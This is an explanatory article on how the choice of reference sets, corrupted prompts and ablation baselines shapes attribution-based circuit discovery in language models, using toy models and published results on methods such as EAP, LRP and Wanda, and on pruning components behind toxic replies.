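# Choosing reference sets for attribution-based circuit discovery: contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour

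## Reference sets, attribution scores and circuits

Circuit discovery is a branch of interpretability research in which researchers look for the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. A language model predicts the next word of a text through an enormous number of small arithmetic steps, most of which have little to do with any one behaviour. Attribution methods are a way to find the steps that matter with little compute. They score every part of the model for its contribution to the output on a chosen collection of prompts, called the reference set, so the scores change when the prompts do.

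A component is any part of the model that a method can score. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) scores neurons, attention heads (units that move information from one word position to another) and single weights (the trained numbers by which the model multiplies its signals). Other researchers score edges, the connections that carry one unit's output to a later unit. GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million weights, has 32,491 edges by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). A circuit is the subset of components that researchers select as responsible for a behaviour.

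*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers write a set of prompts to represent a task, score every edge on every prompt, and average each edge's scores over the set. They then keep the smallest group of top-ranked edges that preserves enough of the behaviour, generally 80% or more, on held-out prompts. To test a group, they ablate (delete the contribution of) everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

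### A model with four connections

A common test case is indirect object identification. The prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right next word is "Mary". To make a corrupted prompt, researchers can change the second half to "Mary gave an apple to", so the right answer becomes "John". The model gives each candidate word a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The output measure, m, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so m is positive when the model prefers "Mary".

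Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model has only four connections feeding into m. Each carries one number, its activation, which the model multiplies by a fixed weight and adds to the total. Connections 1 and 2 respond to which name occurs twice and push towards the other name. Connection 3 also responds to which name occurs twice, but pushes weakly towards the repeated name. Connection 4 pushes towards whichever name comes first. Mary comes first in both prompts, so its activation is the same in both.

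| Connection | Activation, clean | Activation, corrupted | Weight | Adds to m, clean | Adds to m, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total m | | | | 5 | −3 |

Researchers commonly ablate a connection by setting its activation to one of three values: zero, its value on the corrupted prompt (activation patching), or its average over a set of examples (mean ablation). *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) applies mean ablation to attention heads because this keeps the model's internal values within their normal range.

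These ablation methods can disagree. If we zero connection 4, m drops from 5 to 4, but if we patch in its corrupted value, m stays at 5. Mean ablation can give either result, depending on the examples. Over prompts that always put Mary first, the average activation is 1 and m stays at 5. Over prompts that put John first half the time (activation −1), the average is 0 and m drops to 4. The choice of examples therefore affects the result even before we apply an attribution method.

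### Four ways to score a component

Ablating every component in turn would be the most direct way to measure each one's effect, but each ablation needs its own run of the model. For GPT-2 small and a thousand prompts, that is over 32 million runs. Attribution methods estimate these effects, or related quantities, in a handful of runs per prompt.

**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates what activation patching would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the output measure, meaning the rate at which m changes as the activation changes:

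score = [a(corrupted) − a(clean)] × ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken on the clean prompt.

For connection 1 this gives (−3 − 3) × 1 = −6, so patching it should lower m by 6, and in the toy model it does. Two forward runs and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) are enough to score every edge. In real models the estimate is rougher, because the gradient can change between the clean prompt and the corrupted one. On a task in which a small model completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores matched true patching effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. They also had to avoid a popular output measure, the KL divergence between the altered and unaltered model's predictions, because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

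**EAP-IG**, the version with integrated gradients that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced, replaces the single gradient with an average over K points on the way from one prompt to the other:

score = [a(corrupted) − a(clean)] × (1/K) Σ ∂m/∂a, summed over K blends of the two prompts' numerical encodings.

Suppose raising connection 1's activation above 1 had no further effect on m. On the clean prompt, where the activation is 3, the gradient would be zero, so EAP would score the connection at zero even though patching it would lower m by 4. Along the path from −3 to 3, however, the gradient is 1 for two thirds of the way, so EAP-IG with many steps gives −6 × 2/3 = −4, which is correct. EAP-IG takes more computation because each step needs its own gradient. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) refines the method with conductance-based scoring,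 which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** needs no second prompt. It starts from the output value and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they put in. In the form that Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use, the share that flows from unit j back to unit i is

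Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ is the activation times the weight and zⱼ is the sum of all such inputs to j.

The rules aim to conserve the total, meaning that the contributions in every layer add up to the output value (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). In the toy model, the four contributions of 3, 2, −1 and 1 add up to the output of 5.

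**Wanda** is the simplest of the four. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, devised it to shrink models by deleting weights, and score each weight by

score = |w| × ‖x‖₂,

the size of the weight times the norm of its input, which is the square root of the summed squares of that input over all tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reference set. Their reasoning starts from a neuron with two inputs. If one input is far larger than the other, a small weight on the large input can matter more than a large weight on the small one, and deletion by weight size alone would remove the wrong one. The imbalance is real: large language models have a few internal features about 100 times the typical size. Wanda takes one forward run and no gradients. Sun and colleagues rank weights only against others that feed the same output neuron.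 Because the formula applies to single weights, it cannot score a whole attention head.

On the example pair the scores come out as follows, with EAP-IG equal to EAP because the toy model has no bends in it.

| Connection | EAP and EAP-IG | LRP | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs a corrupted prompt | yes | no | no |

The methods disagree about connection 4. EAP and EAP-IG give it a score of zero because anything that is the same in both prompts cancels in the subtraction. LRP and Wanda give it credit because it adds to m on the clean prompt. Wanda's formula has no term for the model's output, and it would return the same four scores on the corrupted prompt, where the model's answer is John.

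With EAP and EAP-IG, the researcher creates a contrast within each example by writing the corrupted prompt. With LRP and Wanda, the researcher has to add the contrast separately, usually by scoring a second reference set and comparing the results. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, an LRP variant that needs a corrupted prompt because it keeps the EAP subtraction and replaces the gradient with the coefficient that LRP would use. The paper compares estimates with true patching effects for the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers (the blocks of neurons between its attention layers), using 100 prompt pairs like the Mary and John one. The correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the gradient version and 0.956 for the *RelP* version.

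Making the comparison outside the attribution method leaves more room for error, as the toy model shows. If LRP is applied to the corrupted prompt with m unchanged, the shares are −3, −2, 1 and 1. Subtracting them from the clean scores leaves 6, 4, −2 and 0, which is the EAP result with the signs reversed. But a researcher might reasonably score each prompt by its own right answer, and so use John minus Mary on the corrupted one. The shares are then 3, 2, −1 and −1, and the subtraction leaves 0, 0, 0 and 2, so only the preference for the first name remains. The two results differ because of the output measure, since the prompts are the same.

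Mishra found the same sensitivity in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. He scored attention heads by how much their ablation raised the model's loss (its error in predicting the text), once on the tokens of the final answer and once on the tokens of the reasoning. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so the model is almost certain of the answer tokens, and ablating a head rarely changes the loss on them much. Across four models, the two rankings correlated at only 0.12 to 0.35. In two models with 1.5 billion parameters, he deleted the lowest-scoring heads under each ranking, 40 of 336 in one model and 44 in the other. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 27.6 and 32.2 points lower with answer-token scores than with reasoning-token scores. Results at 7 billion parameters, from three repetitions each, were too noisy to show which scores worked better.

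### From scores to a circuit

Each example yields one score per component, and the researcher averages these scores over the reference set (Wanda instead pools the tokens inside its norm). The averaging method differs between papers. Syed and colleagues describe taking the absolute value of each score and then the mean, while Wu and colleagues average the signed scores and then rank by absolute value. A connection that scores −6 on one prompt and 6 on another gets 6 by the first method and 0 by the second.

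Syed and colleagues then keep the top k edges in the ranking. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues instead delete from the bottom of the ranking for as long as task performance stays above a threshold, and call what is left the circuit.

To judge the result, researchers compute its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

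Here m(C) is the output measure with only the circuit C intact, m(G) is its value for the full model G, and m(∅) is its value with every component ablated. If ablation means patching in corrupted values, m(∅) is the full model's value on the corrupted prompt. In the toy model, m(G) is 5 and m(∅) is −3, so the denominator is 8.

A circuit built from the EAP ranking starts with connection 1, which alone gives m = 3 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 3 and a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75, short of the 80% target. Adding connection 2 raises m to 7 and faithfulness to 10/8 = 1.25. Faithfulness exceeds 1 because connection 3, which lowers m in the full model, is outside the circuit, and patching has turned its −1 into +1. The circuit's output therefore favours Mary more strongly than the full model's does. Faithfulness can also fall below 0. With only connection 3 intact, m is −5, lower than with nothing intact, and faithfulness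 is −0.25.

A score above 1 is therefore no better than a score of 1, and Wu and colleagues report the distance from 1 instead. By this measure, connection 1 alone and connections 1 and 2 together do equally badly, at 0.25 each. Wu and colleagues also trace many of the extreme values to the denominator, which is small when the full model's output hardly differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt. A small discrepancy then produces a huge ratio. For example, if m changes by 0.2 in the full model and by 1 in the circuit, faithfulness is 5. The score also depends on the type of ablation. With zero ablation, m(∅) is 0 and connections 1 and 2 together give m = 5, so their score falls from 1.25 to exactly 1.

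Faithfulness is a comparison between a circuit and the model. To compare two circuits with each other, researchers use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The top three connections are 1, 2 and 3 when ranked by the absolute EAP scores, and 1, 2 and 4 when ranked by the signed LRP scores. The circuits share two of four connections, so their overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Changing one connection out of three halves the overlap, so a published overlap that looks low may reflect only a small difference between circuits. For comparison, two circuits that each took 5% of a model's edges at random would have an overlap of only about 0.026.

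### What the reference set asks

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use the same scoring methods for three purposes, changing little except the reference set and which end of the ranking they cut from.

When the reference set is general text, attribution scores can be used to identify the weights that matter least to the model's general performance. The researchers used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, as the reference set and deleted the lower-scoring half of the weights in each row of the model's weight matrices. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose from 5.48 to 7.14 with LRP scores and to 6.94 with Wanda. Deleting weights by size alone, with no reference set, raised it to 16.13.

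With prompts from one task, the scores show which components the model needs for that task. Here the researchers ran OPT, a model with 125 million parameters, on sets of 128 sentences like the Mary and John example, and deleted low-scoring components to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task. LRP found the smallest circuits, as one might expect of a method that starts from the output. Wanda's were larger, and those from plain gradients and activations were larger still. A component can rank high on a task set and low on general text. Few sentences on the web depend on who gave what to whom, so connections 1 and 2 might well rank near the bottom on general text, and a researcher who used that ranking to compress the model would then delete the components that rank highest on the task set.

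The third kind of set shows bad behaviour, such as the 93 prompts to which OPT gave highly toxic replies, and this time the researchers want to delete the components with high scores. But a toxic reply is also a grammatical English sentence on some topic, and LRP or Wanda will give high scores to whatever helped produce it, much as they did with connection 4. Deleting the highest-scoring components could therefore stop the toxic replies by leaving the model unable to write English. To avoid this, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues also score general text and look for components that matter for the toxic replies but little for anything else.

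## Contrast between two versions of one prompt

With EAP and EAP-IG, the corrupted prompt determines which components can receive a nonzero score. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one in the EAP formula. Syed and colleagues use the reverse order. In *MIB*'s version, a positive score marks a component that raises m. Suppose a component has an activation of 5 on both prompts and a gradient of 2. Its score is (5 − 5) × 2 = 0, even though setting its activation to zero might lower m by 10 and leave the model unable to do the task. If an average activation of 1 replaces the corrupted activation, the same component scores (5 − 1) × 2 = 8.

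Wu and colleagues define a behaviour as the output measure on the clean prompt minus the output measure on the corrupted one. In one of their examples, the clean prompt is "The book on the table", the corrupted prompt is "The books on the table", and the behaviour is the shift from plural to singular verbs. The model also has to predict that a verb comes next, but this is true of both prompts, so their definition excludes that step.

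### Five baselines for one sentence

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to" allows many contrasts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three components add their activations directly to the logit of "Mary", so that every gradient is 1:

- The repeat detector has an activation of 2 if the second name in the sentence occurs again, −2 if the first name does, and 0 if neither does.
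- The Mary detector has an activation of 3 if "Mary" occurs in the prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- The name predictor has an activation of 4 if a person's name should come next. Its average over general text is 1.

On the clean prompt, the logit of "Mary" is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The table gives each component's score against five baselines. The last column gives the faithfulness of a circuit that contains only the repeat detector, with the other two components set to their baseline values.

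| Baseline | Repeat detector | Mary detector | Name predictor | Faithfulness of repeat detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name swapped: "Mary gave a bottle to" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeated name replaced by a third: "Bob gave a bottle to" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All names unrelated: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a bottle to" | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average over general text | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
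| Zero | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.22 |

Swapping the repeated name keeps both people in the sentence, in the same order, and changes only which of them acts. The Mary detector and the name predictor therefore score 0. The repeat detector scores 4, twice its activation, because the swap reverses its signal and pushes the model towards the wrong name.

Replacing the second "John" with a third name removes the signal without reversing it. The corrupted prompt names three people and has no right answer. Mueller and colleagues use this corruption for their circuit tests, and so does *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to have smaller circuits. According to Mueller and colleagues, replacing a name with a random one also changes the task to choosing the right name over a random one.

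When all three names change, the Mary detector also gets a score, but the name predictor still cancels because a name comes next in both sentences. An average over many such sentences with different names would have much the same effect. The name predictor scores only against an average over other text, or against zero. A zero baseline holds nothing fixed, but a component may never have an activation near zero in normal use, and setting it there can disturb the rest of the model in ways unrelated to the task.

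In the faithfulness column, a circuit containing only the repeat detector looks like a complete explanation when the reference is the prompt with a swapped name, because patching leaves the other two components at full strength. With zero as the reference, the same circuit accounts for less than a quarter of the logit.

For each sentence of this type, Mueller and colleagues provide eight altered versions, some of which leave the right answer unchanged. One reverses the names in the first clause, which gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". In the four-connection model of the previous section, this changes the activation of connection 4, which pushes towards the first name, from 1 to −1. Connection 4 now scores 2, while connections 1 to 3 score zero because John is still the repeated name. The same model and clean prompt therefore yield two circuits with no component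 in common.

### Changing only the corruption

The difference also appears in real models. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested it on GPT-2 small in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using 500 sentences like the Mary and John one. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, restored one attention head's output to its value on the clean prompt, and measured how much of the logit difference this recovered. (EAP estimates the effect of the opposite operation, putting a corrupted value into the clean run.) They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

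Zhang and Nanda used a circuit that Wang and colleagues (2023) had worked out by hand as a comparison. In that circuit, name mover heads copy a name to the output, and negative name movers make that name less likely. S-inhibition heads largely determine which name the name movers copy. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts once by swapping the repeated name, and once by replacing the two names in the first clause with unrelated ones, leaving the later "John" in place.

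| Type of head | Detected with the repeated name swapped | Detected with the first two names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative name movers | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Only three of the nine heads that appear in either column appear in both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the swap traces which name or position is the answer, while the replacement traces where the model handles the names themselves. The second column contains no S-inhibition heads, even though their signal should change because no name repeats in that corrupted prompt. The direction of the patch likely explains their absence. Restoring an S-inhibition head can turn the name movers back to the position where "Mary" stood, but that position now holds "Alice", so "Mary" gains little. If so, the patch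 fails to detect a head that is necessary for the answer because the corrupted run also lacks the name "Mary".

A broad corruption can also interfere with the output measure. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to about 0.0005. Components that push against the answer could not lower it much further, so Zhang and Nanda missed both negative name movers when they measured probability. They could still detect negative name movers with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

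Zhang and Nanda also tried adding random noise to the model's encoding of the key word, which requires no second sentence. On the Mary and John sentences, the name movers normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information, since the model was never trained on such inputs.

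Noise can give sharper or blurrier results than real replacement words. On 145 pairs of prompts about facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, noise produced a peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL two to five times as high as swapping in another landmark did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping in other numbers gave the sharper peak, by up to four times. Zhang and Nanda recommend using real replacement words, and noise only where no matching word exists.

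### Changing only the ablation

The baseline also affects tests of a finished circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit of Wang and colleagues and changed only the test. Wang and colleagues had replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three different names, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues used activations from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, the circuit's score fell. The drop was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads but not when they ablated edges. Faithfulness also rose steadily as they included more sentences in the average.

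Other choices also had large effects. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the scores substantially, and the median went well above 100% when ablation was restricted to the word positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. The circuit was the same in all these tests. Miller and colleagues point out that if the original researchers had used a different test, they might have trusted their circuit less and added other edges to it.

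There could still be one true circuit, which scores high or low depending on whether the test is good or bad. Miller and colleagues examined this with tiny models whose weights a compiler generates from a known program, which leaves no doubt about the correct circuit. One such program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge in the model carries information about position and nothing else that the model uses. This information is the same in every prompt, so patching in the edge's value from another prompt changes nothing, and the circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation removes the position information, and the model fails.

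Conmy and colleagues (2023) counted edges like this one as part of the correct circuit when they compared three discovery algorithms, and all three seemed to miss part of it. But the algorithms worked by patching in values from other prompts, or by approximating this. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by the same kind of ablation, and made all three algorithms work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. The earlier failure therefore arose at least partly because the task was defined in two different ways. Miller and colleagues say that in the Mary and John case, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one who takes that behaviour for granted. Their advice about mean ablation depends on which text the mean is taken over. Replacing the name predictor's output with its mean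 over sentences that call for a name preserves its contribution, but using its mean over general text mostly removes it.

Mueller and colleagues varied the ablation at the discovery stage. They ran EAP with corrupted prompts, with average activations, and in some models with "optimal" ablation, which uses constant values trained to do as little damage as possible. They then measured how far each circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. A score of 0 is best, and random circuits scored about 0.7. On sentences like the Mary and John one, the results were:

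| Model | Corrupted prompt | Average | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.25 | – |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.04 | – |

Corrupted prompts scored best in every model, but the test favoured them. Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit by patching in corrupted activations, so only the circuits discovered with corrupted prompts were tested with the same ablation used to find them. They say they expected this result. The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit, which let them check the ranking of edges against the true circuit without any ablation. There, corrupted prompts scored lowest, at 0.73, compared with 0.78 for averages and 0.77 for optimal constants, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gap is small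 and comes from a single model, but it does not support the idea that corrupted prompts find truer circuits in general. The main results do show that a circuit discovered against one baseline can look much worse when tested against another.

### Is the smallest change the best one?

Researchers often advise changing as little as possible between the two prompts, as in a controlled experiment. Linguists call such a pair a minimal pair. If only the repeated name differs, a component with a high score must respond to that name or to something that follows from it. If the corrupted prompt came from a different story, the high-scoring components could be responding to the setting, the sentence length or the verb.

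The edit that changes the fewest characters does not always change the fewest variables. In one example from Mueller and colleagues, "The sum of 27 and 64" becomes "The sum of 24 and 64". Only one digit differs, but 7 + 4 carries a one and 4 + 4 does not, so attribution will pick out components that handle carrying as well as those that read the digit.

The same problem arises in grammar. In "The key to the cabinets", the second noun is an attractor, a word that could mislead the model into using a plural verb. Changing only "key" to "keys" gives "The keys to the cabinets", so the two prompts differ both in the subject's number and in whether the attractor conflicts with it. *Circuit Condensation* avoids this by changing both nouns, as in "The keys to the cabinet". This edit is larger, but the contrast is cleaner because the attractor stays opposite in number to the subject.

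A small edit can also make a task much harder for the model. Mueller and colleagues replaced the option labels A to D in multiple-choice questions with random letters. Qwen-2.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 52% on simple questions about colours, and from 73% to 26% on easy school science questions. Comparing the original and altered prompts would contrast a model that can do the task with one that often cannot, so it makes sense to check the model's accuracy on the corrupted prompts as well, if they have a right answer.

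Even a perfect minimal pair hides whatever the two prompts share, which is sometimes what the researcher wanted to find. For example, one of the science questions asks how a tiger gets its stripes, and the right option is "from its parents". The questions vary so much in content and wording that Mueller and colleagues could not change their meaning in a uniform way, so they changed only the format, such as the order or labels of the options. Reordering the options changes the right letter from D to B but leaves the right fact the same. A component that retrieves the fact about tigers could therefore have the same activation on both prompts and score zero. The resulting circuit may explain how the model selects a letter but not how it retrieves the fact.

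The size of the change also varies between tasks within a single paper. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the corruption for logical expressions changes one element, such as "or" to "and", to flip the truth value. For arithmetic, it pairs each problem with a random problem in the same format with different numbers. The arithmetic contrast exposes components that read any of the numbers, while the logical one can hide components that read the unchanged parts of the expression. If one circuit were larger than the other, the corruptions could explain part of the difference.

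It is less clear how much a minimal pair hides in practice. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in a missing amino acid in a protein containing two copies of the same segment. For the corrupted version, they replaced every amino acid in the intact copy with the one that most readily takes its place in evolution. A neuron that responds equally to an amino acid and its substitute should cancel out in this contrast. Yet some of the high-scoring neurons responded to groups of biochemically similar amino acids, so the contrast had not hidden all such neurons.

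A minimal pair is therefore the best choice for studying one variable, such as how the model selects the name to give, but a poor one for finding everything the answer depends on. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different words in turn, which can recover more of the mechanism than any one contrast. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, uses edits that change the answer as the contrast for finding a circuit, and edits that preserve the answer to test whether the circuit's effect survives a superficial change.

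### Why toxicity seldom has a corrupted version

Every example so far has a short right answer that depends on an identifiable part of the prompt, but toxic replies usually have no such answer and no such part. Consider the prompt "My neighbour blocked my driveway again, and I think he", which a model might continue with an insult. Changing only "blocked" to "cleared" would probably produce a friendlier reply. But the components that respond to this change may be the ones that distinguish an offence from a favour, which a polite model also needs so that it offers sympathy only for the offence. To isolate toxicity, the corrupted prompt would have to keep the offence and remove only the model's tendency to answer it with abuse, and there may be no word in the prompt that can be changed to do this.

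Choosing an output measure is also difficult. For the Mary and John sentence, the difference between two logits captures the whole choice. Wu and colleagues extend this to groups of words by comparing all singular verbs with all plural ones, and a researcher could likewise compare a list of insults with a list of polite words. But a reply such as "should be driven out of town" contains no insult, and its first word, "should", could just as well begin a polite suggestion. A measure based on one word can therefore miss toxicity that emerges over several. Scoring the whole reply does not solve this, because once two replies diverge, each later word depends on different earlier words, and the comparison includes every other difference between the texts.

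EAP also needs each word in one prompt to have a counterpart at the same position in the other, because it subtracts activations position by position. If the corrupted prompt is one token longer, every later subtraction compares unrelated words. *CircuitKIT* filters out pairs whose token counts differ. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with longer texts, in which a model reasons through logic problems, and keeps a pair only if both prompts have an identical structure. This is practical because a program generates the problems and can replace any pair that fails. The 93 prompts that drew toxic replies from OPT came with no such generator, so a researcher who discarded every prompt without a well-matched partner might have few left.

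Some toxic behaviour does allow a natural pair of prompts, for example when a single word reliably triggers it. *CircuitKIT* can also synthesise corrupted prompts where the data has none, and can report how much they change the model's behaviour and the prompt's meaning. For toxicity, it is hard to change the behaviour while preserving the meaning, because an edit large enough to stop the abuse will often change the subject as well. Noise, zero and average ablation do not need a second prompt, but none of them separates abuse from ordinary sentence writing. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues instead compare whole sets of prompts.

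## Contrast between a set of bad behaviour and a control set

When researchers compare two reference sets, they score every component on each set separately and average the scores within each. Every component then has a behaviour score, such as its average over prompts that draw toxic replies, and a control score, such as its average over general web text. Researchers combine the two in one of these ways:

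- **Subtraction:** They take the control score minus the behaviour score, and remove the components with the lowest results first.
- **Ratio:** They divide the behaviour score by the control score, and remove the components with the highest results first.
- **Set difference:** They list the top-scoring components for each set, and remove those that are on the behaviour list but not on the control list.

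Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use subtraction. Ratios and set differences are common in machine unlearning, where researchers try to remove some knowledge or skill from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. These researchers call the behaviour set the forget set and the control set the retain set.

The three methods can select different components from the same scores. Here are four components with invented scores:

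| Component | Control | Behaviour | Control − behaviour | Control − behaviour, with behaviour doubled | Behaviour ÷ control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.30 | −0.40 | −1.70 | 1.4 |
| C | −0.45 | 0.02 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.28 | −0.58 | 15.0 |
| Order of removal | | | A, C, B, D | B, A, D, C | D, A, B, C |

A and D are the components to remove, since both contribute to the behaviour and very little to general text. B has the highest score on both sets, perhaps because it helps to form any grammatical sentence. C hardly affects the behaviour, and on general text it pushes against the word the model predicts. Subtraction still removes C second, because −0.45 − 0.02 = −0.47, nearly all of which comes from the control set.

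### The scale of the scores

If all the behaviour scores double, subtraction removes B first, although B matters most to general ability. Ranking by the ratio still gives the same order, because every ratio doubles.

Scores can differ in scale between the two sets for reasons unrelated to what the components do. LRP scores add up, at least approximately, to the output value. Suppose the logit of the predicted word averages 10 on general text and 20 on the toxic prompts. The scores will then add up to about twice as much on the toxic prompts, even if every component contributes the same proportion of the output on both sets.

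Wanda scores grow with the square root of the number of tokens, so the length of the texts matters. A control set of 128 passages of 2,048 tokens has 262,144 tokens, while 93 behaviour prompts of 20 tokens have 1,860. If the input activations are equally large on average, the control scores will be about 12 times the behaviour scores. Subtraction then gives almost the same ranking as the control scores alone, so the researcher deletes the weights that matter least to general text, as in compression. Dividing each sum of squared activations by the number of tokens in its set avoids this.

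Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, give the control set an explicit weight, λ. One of their formulas is

score = ReLU(behaviour − λ × control),

where ReLU replaces negative results with zero. They apply it to average activations and use the result to decide how strongly to alter each one, but the comparison is the same subtraction with the sign reversed. Doubling the behaviour scores has the same effect on the ranking as halving λ. A researcher who subtracts without a weight has therefore still chosen one, through the scales that the two sets happen to have. In the example, λ = 2 reduces B to zero, because 1.30 − 1.80 is negative. But it raises C to 0.02 + 0.90 = 0.92, ahead of A at 0.40 and D at 0.26.

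Researchers can also normalise the scores before subtracting, for example by dividing each set's scores by its largest absolute score. The next table shows how this changes the order of removal, with and without the signs of the scores.

| Scores that enter the subtraction | Order of removal |
|---|---|
| Signed | A, C, B, D |
| Signed, behaviour doubled | B, A, D, C |
| Signed, normalised | C, A, D, B |
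| Absolute | A, B, D, C |
| Absolute, behaviour doubled | B, A, D, C |
| Absolute, normalised | A, D, B, C |

Normalisation protects B from changes in scale but moves C to the front of the removal order. Taking absolute values moves C to the back but doesn't protect B. Only the combination removes A and D before B and C.

Dividing by the largest score makes the result depend on a single component. If one component scores unusually high on the toxic prompts, all the other behaviour scores shrink relative to the control scores. Dividing by the average absolute score is less sensitive to this and gives the same order here. Normalising after the subtraction does not help, because dividing all the combined scores by the same positive number cannot change their order. Chen and colleagues do this, dividing by the maximum to put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

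### Signed and absolute scores

Taking the absolute value of the behaviour score can lead to removing components that suppress the bad behaviour. Suppose a fifth component, E, scores 0.05 on the control set and −0.80 on the behaviour set, because it pushes against toxic words. With signed scores, the difference is 0.05 − (−0.80) = 0.85, and E is removed last. With absolute scores, it is 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75, so E is removed first, and the model may become more toxic. One solution is to use the absolute value only for the control score. A, B and D keep their differences of −0.50, −0.40 and −0.28, while C rises to 0.43 and E stays at 0.85, so neither C nor E is removed early.

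What to do with C is less clear. If a component lowers the logit of the right word on general text, removing it might improve the model's predictions, but it might also make the model more overconfident. When compressing a model, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues rank weights by the absolute value of their scores, so they would keep a weight like C. For toxicity and repetition, they sort by the signed differences instead, so C would be among the first to be removed.

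Scores of opposite sign cancel in an average, so the researcher has to take the absolute value of each example's score before averaging. This matters more for general text than for a narrow behaviour set, because a component's score is more likely to be positive on some examples and negative on others when the text is varied.

### Ratios and small denominators

A ratio does not depend on the scale of either set, but it becomes unstable when the control score is close to zero. D has a ratio of 15 because its control score is 0.02. If a different sample of web text gave 0.04, the ratio would drop to 7.5, while the difference would change only from −0.28 to −0.26. A component that scored 0.0001 on the control set and 0.01 on the bad behaviour set would have a ratio of 100 and be deleted first, although deleting it would change very little.

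With signed scores, a component that opposes the behaviour can also have a high ratio. For example, a component that scores −0.01 on the control set and −0.30 on the behaviour set has a ratio of 30. Unlearning researchers generally avoid this problem by using importance measures that cannot be negative.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call their version selective pruning. They rank neurons by

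score = I(forget) / (I(retain) + ε),

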